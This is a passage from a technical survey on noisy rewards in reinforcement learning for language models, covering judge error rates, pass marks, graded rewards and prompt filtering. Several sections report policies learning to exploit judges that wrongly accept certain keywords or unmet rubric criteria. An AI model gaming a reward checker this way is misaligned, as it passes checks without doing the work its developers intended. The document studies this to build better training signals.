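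Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on incomplete rubrics got worse only gradually, while reversing the criteria cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9. A missing criterion resembles a false negative because the policy gets no credit for something it did well. But a missing criterion withholds that credit from every rollout in the group, whereas a judge that misreads a response may penalize one good rollout and reward the others. The second pattern was more harmful in the programming experiments.

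Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most tasks are mathematical. Qwen tolerated false negatives better than OLMo did in the arithmetic runs, and flipped rewards better than Llama did, so results from Qwen may understate the harm false negatives do to other models.

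## The acceptance threshold: trading false negatives for false positives

Lowering the acceptance threshold, which is the score an output needs to pass, reduces false negatives without any improvement to the judge. It also lets more bad outputs through, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does in training.

### Moving the pass mark

Imagine a judge that rates outputs on a 10-point scale. A developer compares its ratings with trusted labels and tries three pass marks.

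| Pass mark | FNR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 5% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 15% | 15% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 5% | 40% | 0.55 |

Lowering the pass mark from 8 to 6 looks like a good trade, because it cuts the FNR by 25 points and raises the FPR by only 10. Lowering it further, to 4, looks like a bad one, because it cuts the FNR by only another 10 points and raises the FPR by another 25.

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots this trade-off for every pass mark. The horizontal axis is the FPR and the vertical axis is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, or 1 − FNR. The three pass marks give the points (5%, 60%), (15%, 85%) and (40%, 95%). The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge rejects everything, to the top right corner, where it accepts everything. If the ratings were random, every point would lie on the diagonal between those corners. As Rad and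 colleagues note, J is a point's height above that diagonal. At a pass mark of 6, J is 85 − 15 = 70 percentage points.

Changing the acceptance threshold only moves the judge along its ROC curve, reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. A more accurate judge has a higher curve, so it can make fewer false negatives and fewer false positives.

### Do settings with the same J train equally well?

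Pass marks of 8 and 4 both give a J of 0.55, but they affect training differently. The table shows the average difference in advantage between a good and a bad rollout in groups of eight, assuming the judge makes only random errors. Groups with identical rewards count as zero.

| Policy's success rate | Pass at 8 | Pass at 6 | Pass at 4 | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.27 | 1.45 | 1.02 | 2.33 |
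| 50% | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.86 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 1.45 | 1.27 | 2.33 |

The pass mark with the highest J gives the strongest signal in every row. Of the other two, the strict mark is better on prompts the policy seldom solves, and the lenient mark is better on prompts it usually solves. At a success rate of 10%, an FNR of 40% mislabels 4% of all outputs, while an FPR of 40% mislabels 36%. At a success rate of 90%, these figures are reversed.

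Rad and colleagues tested an extreme version of this comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed the unit tests' verdicts in two settings, both with a J of 0.3. In one, the checker rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones. In the other, it accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones.

The policy trained with false negatives solved 16.0% of the validation problems, and the one trained with false positives solved 14.6%. Training with an error-free checker gave 20.8%, up from about 12.8% before training. These are averages over five runs. The 1.4-point difference between the policies trained with false negatives and false positives is about eight of the 594 validation problems, so variation between runs may explain part of it.

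Still, false negatives should do less harm than false positives at such a low success rate. At 12.8%, the calculation behind the table gives an average difference in advantage of 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives. Rad and colleagues instead link their result to their formula for late training, but that formula applies only once nearly all outputs are good. It also predicts the opposite of what they found, since it has bad outputs disappearing faster when the FNR is zero. For random errors, the two settings should be equally effective at a success rate of 50%, and the false negatives should do more harm above that.

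### Precision or J?

Developers get conflicting advice about which errors to avoid, and Gupta and Joshi list this among the field's open disagreements. One recommendation is to maximize J, and the other is to favour *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are good, even if *recall* (1 − FNR) falls.

If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the hypothetical judge has a precision of 57% at a pass mark of 8, 39% at 6 and 21% at 4. Of these three marks, 8 gives the highest precision, although 6 gives the highest J. A pass mark of 10 might raise precision further but reject almost every good output, so a developer who chooses the mark by precision also needs to set a minimum recall.

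Choosing a judge by precision can also give a different result from choosing one by J. In the citation benchmark by Leung and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B had higher precision than GPT-5.4-mini (about 86% versus 57%) but a lower J (0.51 versus 0.68).

Much of the case for precision came from the first version of the paper by Plesner and colleagues, published in April 2026, in which they advised developers to increase precision even if recall fell. They based this advice on the two training runs with LLM judges described earlier. Both judges had a recall above 90%, but the smaller, less precise judge produced the weaker policy (70.4% against 87.1%).

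In the revised version, Plesner and colleagues no longer draw that conclusion. The two judges differed in more than precision, and each graded programs from the policy it was used to train. Precision depends on the policy as well as the judge. For example, a judge with an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 20% has a precision of 97% when 87% of programs are correct, but only 83% when half are. The smaller judge's low precision may therefore be partly a result of poor training as well as a cause of it.

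In their other experiment, they trained Qwen3 8B with 25 combinations of error rates, setting the FNR and FPR separately to values between 5% and 50%. This is a less direct test than it looks, because they applied the errors to whole groups, using the design with two random draws described earlier. In that design, either kind of error on its own only removes the group's gradient, so a false positive alone never favours a wrong program over a correct one.

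An FNR of 40% with an FPR of 5% therefore has the same effect as an FNR of 5% with an FPR of 40%. In both cases, the advantages are correct in 57% of groups, vanish in 41% and reverse in 2%. The penalty for responses without a code block changes these percentages, but almost equally in both cases. The best scores were 89.1% and 88.7%. Another pair with swapped rates, 50% and 15%, scored 86.0% with more false negatives and 88.6% with more false positives. Nearly every combination had only one run, and since the errors in each pair were statistically equivalent, differences of this size must come from chance.

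*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for reducing false positives. It concerns best-of-N selection, in which a system samples N answers and returns one that the checker accepts. If the checker makes no false negatives, the chance that the returned answer is good approaches this limit as N grows:

limit = p / (p + (1 − p) · FPR)

With a success rate p of 10% and an FPR of 5%, at most 69% of accepted answers are correct, however many answers the system samples. If the checker's only errors are false negatives, the system needs more samples to find a good answer.

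This argument does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because training can keep raising p, and with it the limit, whereas selection leaves the policy unchanged. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, random false positives therefore don't cap performance as long as J is positive. When the checker makes both kinds of error, the limit equals its precision, so false negatives can lower the limit too. For the invented judge with a pass mark of 8, the limit is 57%.

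### False positives the policy can learn to produce

Systematic errors are a better reason to worry about false positives. If a judge wrongly accepts outputs with a certain feature, training makes that feature more common, and the false positive rate rises. Systematic false negatives usually become rarer, because the policy learns to avoid whatever the judge rejects.

One version of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic checker accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the correct number. By about step 50, the false positive rate had risen to nearly 100%. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, so little gradient remained and accuracy stopped improving.

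The researchers then made the rule stricter, so that the checker accepted a wrong answer only if it erred in one direction, for example by being too high. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and lowered the initial FPR, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided rule taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A stricter rule with a higher initial J can therefore still be worse for training.

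When the checker accepted any output containing a chosen keyword, accuracy depended on the keyword. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen reached 64.3% with one keyword and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a feature as the average advantage that outputs with the feature would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if those outputs are usually better than the rest of their group.

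They tested this explanation by training on many different trigger phrases:

- If a phrase was common at first and had a positive conditional advantage, accuracy stopped improving too early. The policy learned the phrase along with some correct arithmetic.
- If it was common and had a negative conditional advantage, accuracy collapsed, because training reinforced a way of answering that usually gave wrong results.
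- If it was rare and had a negative conditional advantage, it became rarer still and did little harm.

Some evidence from LLM judges supports this. Gupta and Joshi report that in the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge. There was no such trend with a strong judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that policies easily learned to exploit judges that don't reason before giving a verdict.

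But not every systematic false positive spreads. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi report that the unit tests' false positives raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

For random errors, the pass mark with the highest J is a reasonable choice. If the same kind of bad output keeps passing and becomes more common, a higher pass mark may be worth the extra false negatives. A higher mark only helps if those outputs score below it, so if the judge gives them a 10, the developer has to fix the judge or its instructions. None of these experiments trained policies on one LLM judge at several pass marks, so this advice is an inference from other checkers.

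A lenient pass mark can also be useful if training relies mainly on rejections. If half of all outputs are good, 8% of those the invented judge rejects at a pass mark of 4 are good, compared with 30% at a pass mark of 8. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* proposes treating rejected outputs as reliable examples of mistakes and accepted ones as unlabelled. This suits checkers that rarely reject good outputs, but the share of mistakes they catch varies widely. Public tests for programming problems caught 82% to 91% of wrong answers, while checks on a set of logic puzzles caught 35% to 56%.

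### Pass/fail or graded rewards

A developer can also avoid choosing a pass mark by using the judge's rating as the reward. Suppose a group has two good rollouts, rated 7 and 5, and two bad ones, both rated 2. The judge has underrated the second good rollout.

| Rollout | Rating | Advantage with a pass mark of 6 | Advantage with the rating as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
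| Good, but underrated | 5 | −0.58 | +0.47 |
| Bad | 2 | −0.58 | −0.94 |
| Bad | 2 | −0.58 | −0.94 |

The pass mark penalizes the underrated rollout as much as the bad ones, whereas graded rewards still give it a positive advantage, though a smaller one than it would get without the judge's mistake.

A pass mark that is far too high can remove almost the whole training signal. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers earned a pass/fail reward. Answers that scored 92%, 89% and 88% on the rubric got no reward. With six answers per group, at most 21 of 1,000 groups could have had a gradient. Two graded rewards gave 62.2% of answers a score above zero. A lower pass mark might also have recovered much of the signal, so these numbers aren't evidence that graded rewards are always better.

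The choice between a strict and a lenient rule may matter little when the policy already succeeds fairly often. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on question answering with two answer-matching rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.0% with exact matching and 48.2% with partial credit. Partial credit helped by 1.2 points on one benchmark and 1.8 on another, so it must have done worse on average across the other three.

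Comparisons of graded scores can be misleading if they rely on the training reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific rubrics and found that continuous ratings reached a higher training reward sooner than ratings in fixed steps. But the judge assigns that reward, so a faster rise could mean better answers or more false positives.

One problem with graded rewards is that GRPO can magnify meaningless differences in score. If eight rollouts are equally good but the judge gives one a 7 and the others an 8, the one scored 7 gets as large a penalty as if a pass/fail judge had rejected it alone. A pass mark of 6 would have given all eight the same reward and therefore no gradient.

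At the other extreme, a judge may give nearly every response the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combined a judge's score for the quality of a response's reasoning with a test of whether the reasoning led to a working result. If the judge gives the whole group the same score, the ranking depends only on the test.

Partial credit can also reward changes that don't make an output good. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning, describes a search agent that earned rewards for words its answers shared with the reference. The graded reward produced a gradient, but the agent began making many unnecessary tool calls, and training collapsed. The guide recommends pass/fail rewards when the task has a clear standard of success and the policy already succeeds sometimes, because many groups then contain both passes and failures and produce a gradient without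 partial credit.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) bases the reward on the judge's estimated probability that an output is good. It first calibrates these probabilities against labels, so that about 70% of the outputs with a probability of 0.7 are good. A good output with an intermediate probability then loses only part of its reward. However, probabilities that are right on average can still be too low for one format and too high for another. They may also become less accurate as the policy's outputs change.

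Ranking the rollouts requires neither a pass mark nor a calibrated score. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge used to train the language model Kimi K3 writes a rubric and then ranks the rollouts through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. But a strict ranking always puts some rollout last, so training on it penalizes some rollouts for an easy prompt even if all of them are good.

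## The filter threshold: when cleaner rewards are worth fewer samples

Moving the acceptance threshold trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse. A filter can reduce both by leaving out the prompts or rollouts that the checker often misjudges, but it also throws away samples with correct rewards. Whether that is worth it depends on how much cleaner the remaining rewards are and how many samples are left.

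### Weighing errors against data

Each update combines a signal with noise. The signal makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely, and if the checker makes only random errors, its strength is proportional to J. The noise comes from everything else in a rollout, such as its wording and length, which the update also reinforces or penalizes. These accidental effects partly cancel out when an update averages over many rollouts. With N independent rollouts, they shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so:

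signal-to-noise ratio ∝ J · √N

*Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) derives the same dependence on N for GRPO, where the squared ratio grows in proportion to the number of rollouts in a group.

Squaring the ratio gives N · J², which makes data and accuracy easy to compare. A checker with a J of 0.5 needs four times as many samples as a perfect checker to produce an equally reliable update. If a filter keeps a share c of the samples (its coverage) and raises J from J₀ to J₁, it pays when:

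c > (J₀ / J₁)²

For example, a filter that raises J from 0.6 to 0.8 has to keep at least 56% of the samples. One that raises J from 0.90 to 0.95 has to keep 90%, so filtering can't help much when the judge is already accurate.

By the same reasoning, dropping a small batch of samples raises the signal-to-noise ratio only if the judge's J on that batch is less than half its J on the rest. Suppose 1,000 samples have a J of 0.8, so N · J² is 640. Adding 100 samples with a J of 0.5 lowers the average J to 0.77 but raises N · J² to 657. If the 100 samples had a J of 0.3, N · J² would fall to 626. Prompts can therefore be worth keeping even when the judge is much worse on them than on others.

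Among other simplifications, the rule treats the noise per sample as constant, although it depends on the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. The more exact quantity is N · J² / σ².

The rule also assumes that every sample contributes to the update, but a group contributes nothing when all its answers receive the same reward. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used Qwen2.5-1.5B to sample about 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Under each of four rule checkers, between 65% and 67% of the groups had identical rewards. A filter that removes mostly such groups loses less signal than its coverage suggests.

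Rollouts for the same prompt are also not independent. The correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier comes from Xin's data, and at that level eight rollouts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Because rollouts are correlated, N should be the number of prompts for a filter that removes whole prompts. A filter that removes a few rollouts from each group may lose less information than it would if the rollouts were independent.

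Finally, the rule ignores that under a KL penalty, a weaker signal makes training end at a worse policy. Extra samples don't fix this, so N · J² can understate a filter's value when the penalty is strong.

### The classical result on flipped labels

The J² in this rule has a precedent in learning theory. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) asked how many examples a learner needs when some labels are wrong. They illustrate the problem with a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from past inspection results, some of them wrong.

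The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. Random errors flip each label independently with probability η, which is below one half, and the learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only with flipped labels, so its disagreement rate is η. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of the examples disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong:

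ε(1 − η) + (1 − ε)η = η + ε(1 − 2η)

The two rates differ by ε(1 − 2η). If both kinds of label are equally likely to flip, the FNR and FPR both equal η, and 1 − 2η is J. The number of examples needed to distinguish two rates grows with the inverse square of their difference, so it grows as 1/J². Raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% halves J from 0.8 to 0.4 and quadruples the number of examples needed. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, and no number of examples is enough. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for reinforcement learning when J is zero.

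*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* finds the same inverse-square growth for much more general families of rules.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) covers the case where a judge's two error rates differ, as they usually do. It adjusts the learner's loss function so that its average over the noisy labels equals its average over the correct ones. The adjustment divides by J, which is 1 − FNR − FPR, and this magnifies random variation. To help people decide which data to buy, the paper uses an upper bound on the learner's error to rank data sets by cost per example times the square of the magnified loss. Apart from a small correction, the best choice is the data with the lowest cost per example divided by J². If two data sets have the same total cost, the better one has the larger N · J².

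Accounting for the compute used in filtering is useful for LLM judges too. If developers have more prompts than they have the compute to use, they can replace discarded prompts, and N becomes the number of filtered samples that the compute budget can produce. A filter that uses little compute can then be worthwhile even if it discards most of the prompts.

Van Rooyen and Williamson also prove a lower bound on the error that any learner can achieve in the worst case. It depends on N · J instead of N · J². Under this bound, a filter that raises J from 0.6 to 0.8 would have to keep 75% of the samples to break even, instead of 56%. They don't know which bound is closer to the truth in general, though the two match for some specific problems. The 1/J² growth in Angluin and Laird's setting and the signal-to-noise calculation both support N · J².

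All these results are for a learner with a set of labelled examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy produces new examples as it changes. The results support the way J and N trade off but don't predict a policy's final accuracy.

They also depend on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the data contains a rare kind of item (10%) and a common kind (90%), and the correct label for both is "positive". Errors flip 60% of the labels on rare items and 48% of those on common items, so 49.2% of all labels are wrong, still less than half. The correct rule disagrees with those 49.2%, but a rule that calls rare items negative disagrees with only 47.2%. More data would therefore make a learner that minimizes disagreements more likely to choose the wrong rule.

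Errors chosen by an adversary are even worse. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), the noise rate in several such models essentially sets a minimum on the learner's error rate. Systematic errors on certain prompts have a similar effect on a policy even without an adversary, because more samples of the same kind repeat them. A filter that removes such prompts can be worthwhile even if its coverage is too low to satisfy the N · J² rule.

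### Rewarding a translation by solving it

The best test of the trade-off is R3S, the system that Liu and colleagues built to train models on mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The background section used it to illustrate the two thresholds. It starts from English problems with known answers, and each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy answers each English problem six times.
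2. A filter keeps the problem for translation if the share of correct answers reaches the filter threshold, which is 1/3 by default, or two correct answers out of six.
3. The policy writes four translations of each problem that passes.
4. The policy tries to solve each translated problem six times, reasoning in English. A translation in the right language and format gets a reward of 1 if at least one try is correct, and 0 otherwise.
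5. The policy practises solving the accepted translations in the target language.

A single GRPO update then uses the English answers, the translations and the target-language answers. The checker is an answer-matching rule throughout. For example, solving the translated problem in English keeps weak reasoning in Thai from counting against a good Thai translation.

To check whether solvability reflects translation quality, Liu and colleagues compared pairs of translations in which the policy solved one version at least once and the other never. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large language model, judged the solvable translation more faithful in 75.9% of pairs and the other in 16.1%. The reward is therefore informative, though it is sometimes higher for the worse translation. In a separate test with mathematical translations, the COMET metric's preferences matched GPT-5's in only 46% of pairs.

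They also tried a graded version that gave half credit when a translation remained solvable but lowered the policy's success rate by at least 20 percentage points. The model trained with this version scored 46.8%, compared with 47.4% with the pass/fail reward. They suggest this may be because success rates based on six tries are too imprecise for finer distinctions.

Without a filter, this reward often gave faithful translations a failing score because many training problems were too hard for the policy. For each language, initial English accuracy was zero on 1,000 of the 3,000 problems and below 50% on the rest.

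### Why the solve rate predicts false negatives

If the policy solves a problem with probability s on each try, and a faithful translation leaves s unchanged, the earlier formula for checks that depend on a later step gives, for six tries:

FNR = (1 − s)⁶

This is 33% when s is 1/6, 9% when s is 1/3, and 2% when s is 1/2. The English solve rate therefore predicts how often the reward will be wrong, and it can be measured using the policy before any translations are written.

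However, the filter uses the number of correct answers in six tries, not s itself, so a hard problem can pass by luck. The table gives results calculated from the formula and the binomial distribution, assuming independent tries.

| Chance of solving the problem in one try (s) | Faithful translation gets 0 | Four faithful translations get mixed rewards | Passes at 1/6 | Passes at 1/3 | Passes at 1/2 |
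|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 74% | 70% | 26% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 53% | 87% | 47% | 11% | 2% |
| 20% | 26% | 70% | 74% | 34% | 10% |
| 33% | 9% | 31% | 91% | 65% | 32% |
| 50% | 2% | 6% | 98% | 89% | 66% |

Hard but solvable problems do the most damage. If the policy can never solve a problem, every translation gets a zero and the group has no gradient, so filtering the problem out saves computing time without changing the update. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, four equally faithful translations get mixed rewards in 87% of groups, and training reinforces some translations and penalizes others by luck.

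The table also shows that a strict threshold can remove useful problems. Raising it from 1/3 to 1/2 cuts the chance that a problem with an s of 33% passes from 65% to 32%, even though the reward is already right for 91% of faithful translations of that problem. By the earlier calculation, a batch of problems is worth dropping only if its J is less than half that of the rest. With few false positives, J falls that low when the policy solves a problem less than about 10% of the time. Six tries aren't enough to identify such problems reliably, since almost half of those with an s of 10% pass a threshold of 1/6. In a pool with many hard problems, the threshold on the measured solve rate may therefore have to be higher than 10%.

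### Four thresholds compared

Liu and colleagues measured reward errors and final performance at four thresholds with Qwen3-1.7B. The final score is the share of answers that are both correct and in the question's language, averaged over the five languages on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics benchmark. J is calculated from the two error rates.

| Filter threshold | Correct answers needed out of six | FNR | FPR | J | Final score |
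|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 0 | 31.3% | 5.3% | 0.63 | 44.1% |
| 1/6 | 1 | 9.3% | 3.1% | 0.88 | 46.6% |
| 1/3 (default) | 2 | 5.2% | 2.2% | 0.93 | 47.4% |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 0.94 | 45.3% |

The rewards get cleaner with every increase in the threshold, but the score peaks at 1/3 and then falls by 2.1 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that at 1/2 the loss of training data outweighs the small improvement in the rewards.

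The 3.3-point gain in the table overstates the benefit of filtering, though, because it includes the effect of hints, a separate technique for problems on which every target-language answer fails. The 44.1% comes from a version of the system without hints, and the 47.4% comes from the full system with them. Changing only the filter raised the score from 44.1% to 45.8% without hints and from 46.5% to 47.4% with them, gains of 1.7 and 0.9 points.

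The runs at thresholds of 1/6 and 1/2 probably also used hints. If so, they should be compared with the unfiltered 46.5%. A threshold of 1/6 then gains almost nothing, and a threshold of 1/2 is 1.2 points worse than no filter.

Translation quality offers more direct evidence that the filter helped. With no hints given to either system, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rated the filtered run's translation better in 56.3% of comparisons and the unfiltered run's better in 15.6%, with the rest tied. The COMET score on general text also rose from 82.1 to 84.7 with the filter.

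The fall at 1/2 has more than one possible cause. Only accepted translations go on to target-language practice, so a stricter filter leaves the policy with fewer translations to learn from and fewer problems to solve in Japanese or Thai. Having fewer problems may have contributed more to the fall.

The evidence is also thin. The sweep covers one model with 1.7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues ran it to check a default they had already chosen. They report one score per threshold with no measure of variation between runs, so chance could account for differences of about a point. In the main results for two other models, including one with 4 billion parameters, they added the filter and the hints together, so those results don't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

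The error rates are uncertain too, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, not people, labeled the translations as good or bad, by majority vote over several judgments. At a threshold of 1/2, the measured FNR of 3.8% is higher than the 2% that the formula gives for a problem the policy solves exactly half the time. Mistaken labels could explain the difference, but so could problems that passed the filter by luck or became harder to solve in another language.

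Liu and colleagues don't specify the denominators either. They call the figures false negative and false positive rates, which suggests shares of good and bad translations. But it isn't obvious why a lower threshold would produce more false positives, since an incorrect translation of a hard problem is unlikely to lead to the right answer. If the figures were instead shares of all translations, false positives could have fallen simply because the remaining problems were easier to translate.

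### Applying the rule to the sweep

Liu and colleagues don't use the N · J² rule, but their error rates are enough to calculate how much data must remain after each threshold increase for the increase to be worthwhile.

| Change in threshold | J before | J after | Share of samples that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/6 | 0.634 | 0.876 | 52% |
| 1/6 to 1/3 | 0.876 | 0.926 | 89% |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 97% |
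| 0 to 1/3 | 0.634 | 0.926 | 47% |

At a threshold of 1/3, about 59% of the problems passed the filter at the start of training and about 85% later. Both are above 47%, so by the rule this filter is better than none, which matches the final scores.

That conclusion is fairly robust. Allowing for the standard deviation of the rewards raises the required share from 47% to 50% if half of the translations are good, and lowers it to 34% if 80% are. If the published figures are shares of all translations and 90% of translations are good, the unfiltered reward has a J of only about 0.12, and the required share drops to 3%. Only the N · J version of the rule is less favourable, requiring 68%, which the filter didn't reach at first but exceeded later.

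Moving from 1/3 to 1/2 is much harder to justify. J rises by less than 0.02, so the stricter filter has to keep 97% of the problems that pass at 1/3. That means at most about one in 30 of those problems can have exactly two correct answers out of six. Liu and colleagues don't report coverage at 1/2, but so few are unlikely. If problems were spread evenly from impossible to trivial, every number of correct answers from zero to six would be equally common, and the stricter filter would keep only 80% of the problems that pass at 1/3. The rule therefore predicts that the move makes training worse, which fits the lower score.

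The choice between 1/6 and 1/3 is closer, so the missing coverage figures matter more. With 59% of problems passing at 1/3, the rule selects 1/3 only if no more than 66% pass at 1/6. Later in training, when 85% pass at 1/3, that limit rises to 95%. The rule may therefore select the looser 1/6 filter at first and the stricter 1/3 filter later, if the error rates stay the same.

A developer can apply the rule without running a full sweep of training runs. They can have the policy answer a sample of prompts, label some of the outputs, and estimate J and coverage at each candidate threshold. But the estimate of J needs to be precise, because the rule squares it. If the true J is 0.93 before filtering and 0.94 after, an error of 0.02 in either estimate would change the required coverage by about four percentage points, which could easily reverse the decision. Large improvements in J, such as the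 one from 0.63 to 0.93, are much easier to recognize from a small sample.

### How coverage grows during training

The share of problems that pass the filter changes during training because the threshold applies to the current policy's solve rate. Qwen3-4B's share started at about 48%, below Qwen3-1.7B's, but overtook it around step 15 and settled at 90% to 91% after 100 steps.

Coverage grows because the filter removes hard problems only from translation training. The policy keeps practising them in English, and once it solves them often enough to pass the filter, it starts translating them too. If the filter removed these problems from training altogether, the policy could learn to solve them only by practising on other problems.

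The threshold therefore also has its greatest effect early in training. The 4-billion-parameter model started with 48% coverage, which would barely have met the 47% requirement, and that requirement is based on the smaller model's error rates. A developer could start with a lower threshold to keep more data, but the hardest problems also produce the most false negatives at that stage.

The benefit of filtering probably shrinks as coverage grows. When the policy can solve most problems, few faithful translations get a zero even without a filter. If the unfiltered FNR has fallen to 10% and the FPR is still about 5%, J is 0.85. A filter that raises J to 0.926 then has to keep at least 84% of the problems to be worth using, which is almost exactly the share that passed late in the Qwen3-1.7B run. Liu and colleagues report one pair of error rates per threshold rather than tracking them during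 training, so we can't tell from their results whether the filter was still worth using at the end.

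## What different filters throw away

Liu and colleagues filter prompts by how often the policy solves them. Other filters compare two models on the same prompt, or keep the prompt and drop some of its rollouts. Each kind of filter discards different good data, so a policy can learn different things under two filters with the same coverage.

| What the filter removes | What it cuts on | How developers set the threshold | Good data most at risk |
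|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, by pass rate | Share of rollouts the checker accepts | Fixed limits, often applied to a new pass rate at each step | Hard problems, and solvable ones with wrongly rejected answers |
| Prompts, by comparing models | Pass rates of a weak and a strong model | Fixed limits, applied once before training | Problems on which the two models do about equally well |
| Rollouts, by reward level | Reward, or rank within the prompt | By testing how well the remaining rewards track true quality | Good answers with middling scores |
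| Rollouts, by vote margin | Lead of the most common answer | A number of votes | Problems on which the correct answer has a narrow lead |

### Groups with equal rewards

The best-known pass-rate filter removes every group whose rollouts all got the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), a report on training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, calls this *dynamic sampling*. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an answer-matching rule accepts or rejects each one. The program drops groups whose answers were all accepted or all rejected, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 42% to 50%. It was the last technique added in a series, so it might have helped more or less on its own.

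The dropped groups had no gradient, so the current update loses nothing, but replacing them takes extra sampling. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance that all G rollouts in a group have the same reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the prompt's acceptance rate. They applied this formula to 215,608 Big-Math problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's results from 64 attempts at each. With eight rollouts, 44% of groups would have equal rewards, and with 64 rollouts, 17% still would. In *Confucius3-Math* (2025), filling a batch took up to 3 to 9 times as many samples.

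Dynamic sampling does not make the rewards cleaner. False negatives in an all-fail group do no harm, and those are the ones it removes. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, calculated the effect on the average penalty for a rejected rollout, which grows by this factor:

1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

For a prompt with a 10% acceptance rate and groups of eight, the factor is 1.92. Nearly half of the rejected rollouts are in all-fail groups, where they get no penalty, and the filter replaces those groups with mixed ones. If the checker's errors are independent, the same factor applies to good rollouts that it wrongly rejects. Gan and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to avoid its failures instead of building on its rare successes. That conclusion seems too strong, because the filter doesn't change the advantages within the groups it keeps, and they still sum to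 zero in each group.

On easy prompts, the filter selects for the checker's errors. Suppose that late in training the policy has mastered 80% of the prompts, meaning it always solves them, and solves each of the others half the time. Suppose also that the checker has an FNR of 5% and no false positives. With a perfect checker, the filter would remove every group from the mastered prompts. With this checker, 34% of those groups contain a wrong rejection, so the filter keeps them. They make up 58% of the filtered batch, and every penalized answer in them is correct. Without the filter, groups like these would make up 27% of the batch. If the filter also drops groups with a pass rate above 80%, it keeps only 6% of the mastered groups instead of 34%.

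Results from other training runs are mixed. *Logics-STEM* (2026) describes a filter that drops a group if its average score is below 0.1 or above 0.95. A run without this filter collapsed early, but it also lacked a filter for overlong responses, so either omission could have caused the collapse. With eight rollouts and pass/fail rewards, these limits remove the same groups as dynamic sampling. With 16, the lower limit also removes groups with a single success, which is often all a hard problem produces.

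*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the opposite result, that dynamic sampling held back further improvement after accuracy peaked around step 75. Its explanation is that the filter can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. But dynamic sampling as *DAPO* defines it keeps or drops whole groups of responses, so this can't be the reason unless the implementation was different.

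### Impossible problems and wrongly graded ones

A pass rate depends on both the policy's ability and the checker's mistakes. If the checker makes no false positives, it accepts a share p · (1 − FNR) of the rollouts, where p is now the true success rate. The rewards alone are enough to estimate this product, but not p or FNR separately.

| True success rate | FNR on this problem | Share accepted | All 8 rejected | All 16 rejected |
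|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 43% | 19% |

The policy cannot solve the first problem. It solves the second more than half the time, but the checker rejects every correct answer, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. Both produce only zeros, so no pass-rate filter can tell them apart, however many rollouts it uses. The problems in the last two rows are just as hard to distinguish, although one is difficult and correctly graded and the other is of medium difficulty and badly graded.

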